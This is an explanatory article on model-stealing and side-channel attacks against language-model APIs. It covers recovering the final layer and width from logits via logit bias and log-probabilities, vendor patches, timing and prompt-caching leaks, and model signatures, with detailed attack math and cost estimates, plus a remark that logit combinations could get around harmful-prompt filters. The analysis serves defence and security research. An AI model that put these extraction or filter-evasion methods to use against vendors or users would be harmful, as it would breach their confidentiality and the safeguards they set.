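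The fourfold price difference between those two models probably has little to do with how well OpenAI protected them. Both had the same query limits, but requests to some models include hidden tokens that customers also pay for. The team counted seven such tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, in a request that otherwise needed only two. Even $8,000 would be a small expense for a rival company, so price alone gave OpenAI little protection.

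### How wide was gpt-3.5-turbo?

Finlayson and colleagues based their published range of 4,600 to 4,650 on nearly 6,000 sets of outputs collected from version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo between 1 and 19 February 2024. They had first tested their method on open Pythia models with widths from 512 to 1,024, where the singular values dropped exactly at the model's width each time.

The range is only an upper limit because faulty outputs don't fit the model's pattern, and each one adds a false direction that makes the model look wider. Finlayson and colleagues point out that 504 faulty outputs would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600. About one output in twelve would have to be faulty, which is a high rate, but the API's inconsistent answers make it more plausible.

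They prefer 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two, but there are clear exceptions. Two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656, and OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. Three times that is 4,608, which falls within the measured range. That may be a coincidence, but it means 4,096 isn't the only reasonable reading of the data.

Carlini's confirmed figures can't settle the question, because they are secret and refer to other versions of the model. But the two studies agree on the method and roughly on the cost. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, collecting enough outputs to describe the last layer's pattern would cost $512 if the API gave consistent answers and $2,724 if it alternated between four copies.

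### What can someone do with the layer?

The stolen layer can't produce text without the earlier layers, which remain secret. An attacker can calculate a version of the internal vector for any prompt whose logits they have collected, but the unknown *G* distorts it. In the altered toy model, for example, the attacker would find (2, 2) where the original had (1, 2).

The same method won't recover the layer before the last one. The attack works because the last layer only multiplies and adds, which preserves combinations of vectors. Earlier layers also contain non-linear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero, that don't preserve those combinations. Carlini's team note in their post that a different kind of attack might still recover more of the model.

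A competitor would gain little directly. Finlayson and colleagues argue that knowing the width would not help it improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the layer might make other attacks easier, or that changes in it could show how a vendor's fine-tuning service works, but they tested neither idea.

A more immediate use of the layer's pattern is to check whether a vendor has changed its model. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia-70m and found that it fitted that checkpoint's pattern but not the patterns of the checkpoints just before and after. If a vendor's logits change while the pattern stays the same, the vendor has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the pattern changes too, the last layer has changed. The same test could catch a company that sells access to another's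 open model without permission, although a little fine-tuning could disguise the model.

The pattern can also reveal tokens that can never be a model's top choice. In the invented model, token 1's logit is always the average of token 2's and token 4's, so token 2 or token 4 always scores at least as high. Finlayson and colleagues say customers could use such tokens to provoke unexpected behaviour.

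For an attacker, the main benefit may be cheaper access to the model's full output. In the invented model, token 3's logit is always the sum of the first two, and token 4's is twice the first minus the second. Anyone who knows these rules can calculate all four logits from only two, even without knowing *G*. For a model of width 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this would cut the number of requests for each new prompt from tens of thousands to about 800. That would make it cheaper to train an imitation model on the outputs or to reconstruct a vendor's hidden prompt. Only one customer would have to pay for the initial work, because the resulting pattern could be published for everyone else to use.

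## Did the 2024 limits on logit bias and log-probabilities stop the theft of that layer?

OpenAI's March 2024 change blocked the published attack and every published variant that relies on logit bias changing the log-probabilities. It left open a slower method that uses only logit bias and took about 15 times as many requests on simulated APIs. Nobody appears to have published a measured attempt to steal the layer from a commercial API since the change.

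### What OpenAI and Google changed

The attack worked because the API added the customer's bias before calculating the log-probabilities it returned. According to an appendix to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, OpenAI changed this so that the bias now affects only which token the model writes. A developer in the forum thread *Logit_bias not working as expected* says the returned log-probabilities come from a separate softmax calculation that leaves out the bias.

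In the invented four-token model, the first prompt gave logits of 1, 2, 3 and 0, and the API listed the top two tokens. Before the change, adding a bias of 5 to token 4 put it on the list with a log-probability of −0.19, next to token 3 at −2.19. Under the new rule, the API returns −0.44 for token 3 and −1.44 for token 2, with or without the bias. The model still outputs token 4, so the attacker learns only that a bias of 5 was enough to produce that output.

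This change would have left a gap if the API still reported the log-probability of every token the model wrote. An attacker could have used a large bias to make the model write almost any token, read that token's unbiased log-probability, and repeated this for other tokens. But the customer who described the change in *Logit_bias does not work now*, and who was looking for a way around it, wrote that the API gave only the most likely tokens' probabilities.

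Google's change is less well documented. Carlini and colleagues list its PaLM-2 model among the vulnerable ones, but neither their paper nor their post states exactly what Google restricted. If Google rejects every request that combines logit bias and log-probabilities, the effect on an attacker is the same as at OpenAI. If it only limits the number of such requests, the original attack still works, but more slowly.

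### What would each defence cost customers?

OpenAI's fix stopped customers from using logit bias to choose which tokens' log-probabilities they saw. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer described having added a bias of 100 to a few tokens so that the list of log-probabilities would show only those. A company that sorts messages into categories might do the same to compare the probabilities of its category names. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another developer asked for a way to do this and learned that OpenAI had disabled the method.

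The longer list that customers reported in March 2024 makes up for some of the loss, because a category name is more likely to appear among 20 tokens than among five. Without the fix, the longer list would have let an attacker read 19 new logits per request instead of four, cutting the number of requests by almost 80%.

Carlini and colleagues discuss several other changes to the interface. The table compares them with OpenAI's.

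| Change | Attacks that read log-probabilities | Attacks that use logit bias alone | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate log-probabilities without the bias (OpenAI) | Blocked | Possible | Probabilities for tokens they choose |
| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in one request | Blocked | Possible | Any use that needs both |
| Remove logit bias | Blocked | Blocked | Fixed output formats, banned words, and steering that imitates fine-tuning |
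| Replace logit bias with a block-list | Blocked, with a condition explained below | Blocked | Promoting a token or adjusting it slightly |
| Limit biased requests per prompt | Blocked if the limit is low enough | Blocked if the limit is low enough | Some privacy, and heavy use of one prompt |
| Detect suspicious queries | Uncertain | Uncertain | Access, if the vendor flags them wrongly |

A block-list lets customers ban tokens but not promote them. Carlini and colleagues say it would prevent their attack, but this depends on how the vendor builds it. A reply in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* points out that if log-probabilities responded to logit bias, a customer could keep demoting the top tokens and reading the ones that replaced them. The same method would work with a block-list if the API calculated log-probabilities after applying it. If the list were capped at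 300 tokens, as OpenAI caps logit bias, this would expose only about 300 tokens per prompt, far too few to find a width of 4,096.

#### Limiting requests for the same prompt

An attacker has to learn at least as many logits for each prompt as the model has dimensions. If each biased request reveals at most five, a vendor could allow each prompt only

*T* = *h* / 5

biased requests, where *h* is the smallest width it wants to hide. For a width of 4,096, the limit would be 819 requests, which reveal at most 4,095 logits.

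The paper describes such a limit as hiding widths of *h* or smaller, but this seems backwards. The limit hides only widths of *h* or larger, since someone with 4,095 logits per prompt could easily find a width of 2,048. A vendor with a single limit would therefore have to set it for its narrowest model. Setting a different limit for each model would reveal the widths, because customers could discover the limits by reaching them.

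Attackers can also open many accounts, so the vendor would have to count requests for each prompt across all its customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that this could threaten privacy. For example, a customer who hit the limit unexpectedly early could infer that others had sent the same prompt.

A provider could instead try to detect the attack, without setting a fixed limit or restricting features for ordinary customers. The attack sends millions of short requests with constantly changing biases, which ought to look unusual. But an attacker can spread the requests out or mix them with ordinary ones, and Carlini and colleagues note that researchers have often broken earlier detectors of this kind. OpenAI had approved their experiments in advance, so the results don't show whether it would have noticed an attacker it hadn't approved.

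### Would a shorter list or a smaller bias have been enough?

A vendor might have tried to keep both features but restrict them. Carlini and colleagues tested an extreme version, in which the API returns only the top token's log-probability and the bias can only be 0 or −1. They considered this much tighter than any practical API, and it stops the attacker from boosting an unlisted token until the API returns its log-probability. The attacker can still recover logits from changes in the top token's log-probability, because probabilities add up to one and making one token less likely makes every other token slightly more likely.

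Suppose that token *t* has probability *p*, and *S* is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. A bias of −1 divides the token's share of that sum by *e* (about 2.718), so the new sum is

*S*′ = *S* · (1 − (1 − 1/*e*) · *p*)

The top token's logit hasn't changed, but the API now divides by a smaller sum. If *y* is the top token's log-probability without the bias and *y*′ is its log-probability with the bias, then

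*y*′ − *y* = −log(1 − (1 − 1/*e*) · *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − exp(*y* − *y*′)) / (1 − 1/*e*)

In the invented model, a bias of −1 on token 4 moves token 3's log-probability from −0.4402 to −0.4197. The formula correctly converts this shift of 0.0205 into a probability of 0.032 for token 4. The paper's main text calls the result a log-probability, but the derivation in the appendix shows that it is a probability. The attacker therefore has to take its logarithm to get token 4's logit, up to the usual unknown constant.

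The method needs only one request per token, plus one without any bias, but it is imprecise. A token with a probability of 0.001 shifts the top token's log-probability by about 0.0006. If the API rounds to four decimal places, the measured shift can be wrong by up to 0.0001, or about 16%. Most tokens are far less likely, since the average probability in a vocabulary of 100,000 is 0.00001. A token with that probability produces a shift of about 0.000006, which would be lost in the rounding.

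A shorter list of log-probabilities or a smaller maximum bias would therefore have been an exploit patch, stopping the original method but not a close variant that gives rough results. OpenAI's fix stops both because customers can no longer change the top token's log-probability by biasing another token.

### Can an attacker manage without log-probabilities?

Logit bias can reveal logits even if the API returns only text. At a temperature of zero, a setting that removes randomness, the model always writes the token with the highest logit. The attacker can raise another token's bias until the model writes that token instead, and the smallest bias that works equals the gap between the two logits.

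The quickest way to find one such gap is binary search, which halves the range of possible answers each time. In the invented model, token 3 leads token 4 by 3. Suppose the attacker knows only that the gap is between 0 and 10:

1. A bias of 5 makes the model write token 4, so the gap is at most 5.
2. A bias of 2.5 isn't enough, so the gap is at least 2.5.
3. A bias of 3.75 is enough, so the gap lies between 2.5 and 3.75.

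Each further request halves the remaining range, so narrowing a range of *B* to an error of *ε* takes about log₂(*B*/*ε*) requests per token. Finlayson and colleagues credit the idea to a 2023 paper by John Morris and others, so it was already public when OpenAI changed its API.

Carlini and colleagues made the search faster by biasing up to 300 tokens in the same request. When the model returns one of them, the attacker learns that its biased logit is at least as high as each of the others, so a single answer provides hundreds of comparisons. The attacker combines these comparisons to narrow the possible range of every logit. Their best version chooses biases that give all the tokens a roughly equal chance of being returned, because an answer the attacker could have predicted reveals little.

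Krystof Mitka's 2024 thesis at the University of Twente, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, presents algorithms that recover the full set of logits from logit bias alone.

#### How precise are the results?

Carlini and colleagues compared the logits each method recovered with the true ones. They measured precision in bits, where each extra bit halves the error. Six bits of precision means an error of about one part in 64, and 23 bits means about one part in eight million.

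| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare four tokens with a reference token | 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Solve for all five listed tokens | 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Watch the top token shift | 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Search many tokens together | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Search many tokens with balanced biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

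*Results from Carlini and colleagues.*

The method that solves for all five tokens should need only 0.2 requests per logit, but it performed worse than the simpler method. A large bias gives the five tokens almost all the probability, and the calculation depends on the tiny amount left over. This magnifies rounding errors, so the attacker has to repeat requests. Finlayson and colleagues had the same problem.

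The best method without log-probabilities is much more precise than watching the top token's log-probability shift. A vendor that withholds log-probabilities but leaves logit bias unrestricted therefore allows a more precise attack than one that returns a single log-probability and limits the bias to 0 or −1.

#### Could someone make the search much faster?

Carlini and colleagues also calculated how much their method could be improved. A response that names one of 300 tokens carries at most log₂(300), or about 8.2 bits of information. Recovering a logit to 18 bits after the decimal point, within a range of 100, takes about 24.6 bits. Any method therefore needs at least about three requests per logit, compared with the 3.7 they achieved.

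Withholding log-probabilities therefore forces an attacker to make extra requests that better software can't easily eliminate. But the limit assumes that every logit is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range and is independent of the others. Real logits cluster, and the last layer makes them depend on one another, so a cleverer method might use both facts to make fewer requests.

By the same calculation, a smaller cap on biased tokens would help only modestly. If only ten tokens could win instead of 300, each answer would provide about 3.3 bits of information, and the minimum would rise to between seven and eight requests per logit.

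### How much more does the attack cost now?

Suppose a model has a width of 4,096. An attacker could find that width by collecting logits for slightly more tokens and prompts than that, say 4,200 of each, which makes 17.64 million logits. If the API returns five log-probabilities, the attacker needs 0.25 requests per logit, or about 4.4 million requests. If it returns none, the best published method needs 3.7 requests per logit, or about 65 million.

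Stealing the whole layer requires logits for the entire vocabulary. The table below is based on an assumed vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 10,000 requests a minute.

| Target | Logits | With five log-probabilities | With logit bias alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 17.64 million | 4.4 million requests, 7 hours | 65 million requests, 4.5 days |
| Whole layer | 420 million | 105 million requests, 7 days | 1.55 billion requests, 108 days |

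The increase is nearly 15-fold in both rows. Carlini and colleagues write that access to both features makes the attack ten times cheaper. They don't show how they calculated that figure, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

The difference in price could be larger, because log-probabilities let an attacker read several positions in one answer. On gpt-3.5-turbo, a request for a single token used nine billable tokens, including the hidden ones. The search with logit bias alone takes 3.7 requests per logit, or about 33 tokens. A request that produced 20 tokens and revealed four logits at each position would use 28 tokens for 80 logits, or 0.35 tokens per logit. If all tokens cost the same, the search is about 95 times as expensive.

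Finlayson and colleagues give a different estimate for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimate that describing the last layer's pattern would cost $512 with five log-probabilities and $16,384 with none, a 32-fold increase. The higher figure assumes 800,000 requests per prompt, or eight per token. Eight fits a base-ten logarithm, but binary search needs base two. Narrowing a range from a width of 100 to one millionth takes about 27 requests per token, which would raise the cost to roughly $54,000. Carlini's faster search would reduce that to about $7,600 at the same price per request, but with less precision.

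#### Is a higher price enough?

None of these sums would stop a large company. Even if the price of attacking the two gpt-3.5-turbo models had risen tenfold, finding their widths would have cost $2,000 and $8,000, and taking their whole layers would have cost $20,000 and $80,000. The extra time and traffic may be better protection, because a vendor is more likely to notice 1.55 billion requests over several months than 105 million in a week.

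Finlayson and colleagues called limits on log-probabilities "theoretically insufficient" and thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining attack being inefficient. They thought removing logit bias would be effective, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. Later work has estimated model widths without logit bias, but with large errors.

An attacker who already has the last layer's pattern needs only 4,096 logits for each new prompt. At 3.7 requests per logit, that takes about 15,000 requests instead of 370,000. Anyone who had collected a model's pattern before the API changed in March 2024 could have kept using it for as long as OpenAI served that model with the same last layer.

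### Which APIs still offer these features?

OpenAI's documentation from 2026 shows that logit bias survived the 2024 changes and that at least one leading reasoning model offers no log-probabilities.

| API or model | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API in general | Added to Chat Completions in December 2023; support depends on the model | Yes, from −100 to 100 | Changelog; help page, July 2026 |
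| GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model | No | Not mentioned | Changelog, 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changelog, 22 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Changelog, 17 November 2026 |
| Cohere's default generative models | Not mentioned | Yes, as an experimental feature when announced | Undated changelog entry, which may no longer apply |

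*Features listed by OpenAI and by Cohere's *New Logit Bias experimental parameter*.*

Some developers have reported that logit bias does not work as documented. A January 2025 thread is titled *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, and a developer in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* reports that the setting had no effect on any OpenAI model in an hour of tests. If that was true of the whole API, the search with logit bias alone could not have worked at the time. It may have been a temporary fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's help page still explained how to use the setting, with no indication that it had stopped working.

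The evidence for Google is thinner. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user on Google's developer forum reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log-probabilities. The user sent the request through an OpenAI-compatible interface, so Google may have supported the feature elsewhere. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also several generations old.

GPT-6 Astra offers an attacker much less than gpt-3.5-turbo did. According to OpenAI's changelog, it supports neither custom temperatures nor log-probabilities, so customers can't switch off the randomness in its output. If logit bias works on the model, an attacker would have to estimate the gaps between logits by counting how often each token appears. The error in such an estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of appearances, so measuring one logit to within 0.01 would take about 10,000 appearances. Finding a width of 4,096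 would require measuring 17.64 million logits, which would take more than 170 billion appearances.

Reasoning models also make the attack harder because they write hidden reasoning before answering, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't let customers turn this off. The reasoning can differ each time, so two requests with the same prompt may have different internal vectors when the answer begins. An attacker who combined their results could therefore be mixing logits computed from different vectors.

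The closest thing to a published retest is a note by the attack's designers in the description of their code, which emulates OpenAI's API on a local model. The description, reproduced on the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms, says the same code could attack OpenAI's real API before 3 March 2024, "but not anymore". It gives no test date or list of models, and it refers only to the attack that reads log-probabilities.

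## What still leaks when an API returns only text?

An API that returns only text still lets customers estimate the probabilities of common tokens by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Response times have also revealed information about other people's prompts and about the design of one OpenAI model. The two timing studies described below recovered neither weights nor training text. Recent methods for reconstructing or identifying a model need more than the text an API returns.

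### What the model-stealing attack ignored

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker learns only what the API's answer contains, and they explicitly excluded response times. A real attacker can also time each answer, so the assumption understates what leaks.

Their warning about unrestricted temperature settings also covered top-k, since either could leak logits over a series of requests. Temperature divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax:

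*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Top-k sampling limits the model's output to the *k* most likely tokens. When *k* is 1, only the most likely token can appear. Raising *k* to 2 allows the second most likely token as well, and the relative frequency of the two reveals the difference between their logits. Each further increase allows one more token, so a customer could work out the tokens' order by raising *k* and repeating the query many times, even if the API returns no probabilities.

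### How many answers does it take to measure a probability?

A customer can estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt *N* times and dividing the number of times the token appears by *N*. If the true probability is *p*, the typical relative error is

*ε* ≈ √((1 − *p*) / (*Np*))

and rearranging this gives the number of answers needed:

*N* ≈ (1 − *p*) / (*pε*²)

Estimating a rare token's probability *p* to within a relative error *ε* takes a number of answers that grows as 1/*p*, because most answers don't contain the token and add little information about it. The number also grows as 1/*ε*², because random errors only partly cancel out, so halving the error takes four times as many answers.

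If a token has a probability of 0.001, estimating that probability with a standard error of 10% requires 0.999 / (0.001 × 0.01), or about 100,000 answers. The token would appear in about 100 of them, give or take 10. About a third of such estimates would be off by more than 10%, and an attacker who wanted to be 95% sure of staying within 10% would need nearly 400,000 answers.

| Token's probability | Answers needed for a typical error of 10% | For a typical error of 1% |
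|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 90,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 0.00001 | 10 million | 1 billion |

An attacker can use the same answers to estimate every token's probability, so the number of answers needed depends on the rarest token the attacker needs. Someone who wants only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can estimate them from relatively few answers. Finding a width of 4,096 takes the logits of more than 4,096 tokens for each prompt, and at least one of those tokens must have a probability below 0.00025. In practice, most would be much rarer, because a few tokens usually have most of the probability.

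Sampling also limits precision. A 10% error in a probability becomes an error of about 0.1 in the logit. Sampling errors are much larger than the rounding errors in the published attack, so they could hide the model's weaker real directions.

Raising the temperature reduces the number of samples an attacker needs to estimate a rare token's logit. At a temperature of 1, a token whose logit is 10 below that of the likeliest token appears about once for every 22,000 appearances of the likeliest token. At a temperature of 2, the effective gap is 5, and the token appears about once for every 148. The attacker then has to double the measured gap, which doubles the error, so equal precision requires four times as many appearances of the rare token. That would still take 37 times fewer samples, but the real reduction is smaller because a higher temperature also makes all the other rare tokens more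 common. If a vendor fixes the temperature, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra, attackers can't reduce the number of samples this way, but they can still estimate logits by counting tokens.

Hiding log-probabilities gives much less protection to memorised text, because the attacker wants the text itself. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will write the whole passage about once in 194 attempts. Log-probabilities could help an attacker find such passages sooner, but anyone who keeps repeating the prompt will eventually get the passage without them.

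### What response times reveal about other users

#### Shared caches

Many providers use prompt caching to save work. They store the intermediate results of processing a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with the same text, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share one cache, a customer can infer from a fast response that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

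In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. For each service, they compared 250 response times for prompts that should have been cached with 250 for new prompts. They counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was below one in 100 million.

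Tests detected prompt caching at eight providers, and seven of those shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached prompts only within a customer's organisation, as both vendors' documentation stated.

An attacker could use a shared cache to check a guessed prompt but not, so far, to read an unknown one. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time and failed because they could not reliably detect whether one more token was in the cache. Repeating the measurement doesn't help much, since the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache. They thought the attack might be easier if the attacker already knew the prompt's template and had to guess only a few personal details.

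After the researchers notified the providers, at least five made changes, and OpenAI stopped sharing its embedding model's cache between customers before the paper came out. Giving each customer a separate cache eliminates this leak, because one customer's prompts can no longer speed up another's. It should also preserve most of the benefit of caching, since different customers seldom send prompts that begin with the same long text.

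#### Faster writing for easy text

Timing can also expose a conversation to someone on the network. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) studied an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider or someone on the same wireless network, who sees when encrypted packets arrive but can't read them.

The timing leak comes from methods that speed up a model on predictable text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The system keeps the draft up to the first token the large model rejects, then continues from that point. Accepted tokens reach the user in quick succession, so the timing of the answer depends on how easy its text is to predict.

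OpenAI's models seem to have become more exposed to timing attacks as they became faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time on easy and hard requests. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo handled easy requests about 10% faster than hard ones, and the April 2024 release handled them twice as fast.

| System | What the eavesdropper tried to tell apart | Accuracy | Accuracy of random guessing |
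|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 API | Two known requests | 94.7% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Opus API | Two known requests | 100% | 50% |
| Open models with five speed-up methods | Medical or programming conversations, after several exchanges | 89.5–99.8% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4o | Medical or programming questions | 82% | 50% |
| ChatGPT website, GPT-4o | Ten languages | 48% | 10% |

*Results from Carlini and Nasr.*

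The tests with two known requests were deliberately easy. One request asked for the first 50 numbers in order and the other for 50 random numbers. The website tests were more realistic, though the eavesdropper still only had to choose from a short list. Some of these results depended on packet sizes. Timing alone gave only 60% accuracy on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Using packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet held raised accuracy to 100%.

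Such an attack also has to be updated over time. On GPT-3.5, the timing pattern learned on the first day worked for weeks and then suddenly stopped working, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

In a more demanding test, Carlini and Nasr recovered digits of a secret number from a prompt without seeing any answers. They assumed an attacker who could add questions to the victim's prompt and time the responses. The best questions were those the large model answered correctly and the small one got wrong, because the disagreement caused a delay. Rewording a question about the first digit raised its success rate from 56.2% to 97.2%. They did this only on open models they ran themselves, with secret numbers from 1 to 1,000.

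A provider can stop the timing leak by sending packets at a constant rate and filling the gaps with empty packets when no token is ready. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would add less than 10% to the traffic and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. That overhead seems low enough to make a complete fix practical, unlike the overhead of most defences against training-data extraction.

#### Do response times reveal anything about the model?

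Both studies mainly concern what users write. A private prompt isn't part of the training set unless the vendor later trains on it, and knowing that someone asked a medical question reveals nothing about the model's weights. The exception among side channels is a filter that blocks training text, because its behaviour can reveal the text it blocks.

Gu and colleagues used the effects of caching on response times to infer an unpublished detail of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They concluded that it was decoder-only, provided that it is a transformer, the standard design for language models. The model responded faster when only the first 95% of a prompt matched an earlier one. In a decoder-only model, each token's internal vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a provider can reuse the stored results for the matching part even if the end of the prompt changes. In the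 other main designs, the vectors also depend on later tokens, so a new ending changes all of them.

Separate caches don't hide the design, because customers can run the test on their own prompts. To hide it, the vendor would have to turn caching off or delay the fast responses to match the slow ones. The delay would preserve the vendor's savings on computing but take away the customer's gain in speed. Since the test reveals a broad category of design and none of the model's weights, a vendor might reasonably accept the leak.

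### Which methods still need more than text?

Since OpenAI restricted log-probabilities in 2024, researchers have found new patterns in the numbers that models produce. Each method that uses these patterns requires the API to return something besides text.

| Method | What the API must return | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from patterns across sequences | Logits after any text the customer chooses | A close imitation, proven only for an idealised kind of model |
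| Ellipse signature | Log-probabilities for thousands of tokens | Which model produced an output |
| Ranking signature | The order of up to a few thousand top tokens | Which model produced an output |
| Layer stealing from rankings | The order of all tokens, or of a large enough share | An approximate last layer |

#### Patterns across whole sequences

The last layer limits the logits for the next token to as many independent directions as the model has dimensions. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a related pattern in longer stretches of text. They built large tables with a row for each opening and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a next token. Each entry was the logit of that token after the opening and continuation. A relatively small number of directions could approximate each table.

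They tested openly released models, including versions of OLMo, Llama and Gemma, with up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations. The singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes, followed the pattern

*σ*ᵢ ≈ *C* · *i*^(−*α*)

where *C* and *α* depend on the model. If *α* is above 0.5, a fixed number of directions can approximate the table to any chosen accuracy, however large the table becomes. If *α* is below 0.5, the number has to grow with the table. OLMo-7b had an *α* of 0.536, while an untrained version of OLMo-1b had about 0.374, so the pattern comes from training and doesn't follow from the last layer's shape.

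An *α* of 0.536 is only just above the threshold. Under the team's general formula, the approximation error is at most a multiple of *r*^(0.5 − *α*), where *r* is the number of directions. At this value of *α*, halving that bound would take over 200 million times as many directions. The team's direct measurements are more encouraging, with the approximation's predictions moving steadily closer to OLMo-7b's as the number of directions increased from 5 to 500.

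Golowich and colleagues also used the pattern to continue a prompt without sending it to the model during generation. They combined OLMo-1b's logits for unrelated prompts, including prompts made of shuffled tokens, to produce 15-token continuations. These were closer to what OLMo-1b would have written than the output of an earlier version of the model. The researchers suggest someone could use this to get around a filter on harmful prompts. However, they needed the model's logits for the original prompt to calculate the right combination. They expect another model could supply the combination but haven't tested this.

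Their theoretical result is closer to model stealing. They prove that an attacker with access to logits can learn a close imitation of an idealised model that fits the pattern exactly, using a reasonable number of queries. They leave open whether this holds for real models, which fit the pattern only approximately.

They also show that learning such a model from samples of its text alone is impractical in the worst case, under a standard cryptographic assumption. This result supports vendors that return only text less than it appears to, because it assumes the attacker can't choose the prompts. The hard cases hide a rule about whether certain secret positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and add random errors to the answers. It is hard to separate the rule from the errors using random samples, but an API customer can choose a prompt, send it repeatedly and average the errors away.

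#### Identifying a model by its probabilities

A model's logits lie on an ellipsoid (a many-dimensional ellipse) that could serve as the model's signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper by measuring how far outputs from four open models lay from each model's ellipsoid. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. Someone checking an output needs details of the model's last layer, but not the prompt or the rest of the weights.

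One proposal is for vendors to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, which could then settle disputes about whether a model had produced a harmful answer. One weakness is that the signature covers each token separately, so someone could save genuine outputs and join them into a sentence the model never wrote.

Collecting the outputs needed to copy the signature would be expensive, even before the attacker did any calculations. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, the outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. They wrote that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial vendor that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

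Investigators who have only text can still try to identify a model by its habits of style or reasoning, or train software to recognise them. These methods need many tokens, whereas investigators can use the ellipse to identify a model from the probabilities for a single token.

#### Identifying a model by the order of its tokens

A vendor might hide the probabilities but still list the tokens in order. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order alone can identify a model, because a model may be unable to produce some orders. In the four-token model from earlier sections, token 1 always ranks between tokens 2 and 4, so only eight of the 24 possible orders can occur. With a real vocabulary, a model can produce only a tiny share of the possible orders, and another model is very unlikely to share any of them.

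The signature is extremely sensitive to changes in a model's weights. After one more training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, the small open model Pythia-70M could no longer produce any of the 100 full rankings collected beforehand. A shorter list can also be enough to tell models apart. In a single test with two versions of Olmo 3 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the first 2,481 tokens of one version's ranking ruled out the other.

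The team also proves that finding a last layer that fits a given set of rankings is computationally hard in general. Particular cases might still be easy, so they tried it on a random matrix with only 128 tokens and a width of 64. Fitting more than 50 rankings usually failed. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 other rankings from the original matrix.

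An attacker who doesn't need an exact copy has an easier task. Finlayson and colleagues report that rankings of the full vocabulary reveal an approximate version of the last layer in open models, contrary to the common assumption that such theft requires log-probabilities. A vendor that hid the probabilities but listed the whole vocabulary in order would therefore still be exposed. The researchers propose shortening the list, which they say can usually be long enough to identify the model but too short to steal the layer.

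A text-only API returns one token at a time, so an attacker would have to rank tokens by counting how often each one appears. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.000010 and 0.000011, the attacker would need about 84 million answers to be reasonably sure which was more likely. A full ranking contains tens of thousands of tokens, many with probabilities even closer together, and the attacker would need rankings for many prompts.

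None of these studies recovers a model's weights from text alone, but none reports an attempt to do so. Their results are therefore only weak evidence that a text-only API protects the weights.

### Can a competitor copy a model from its answers?

A competitor can imitate a model without its weights or logits by training another model on its answers. Developers call this distillation and use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The imitation only has to do well on the tasks the competitor cares about. Probabilities make the training more efficient, because they show how the original model rated the alternatives to each token it chose, but the text alone is enough to train on. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs threaten vendors more than distillation already does. For a competitor that wants a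 usable product, distillation seems the greater threat, since a stolen last layer can't answer questions by itself. The vendor can limit how many answers each customer buys, but it can't withhold the text without giving up the service.

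## Which defences remove the cause, and what do they cost?

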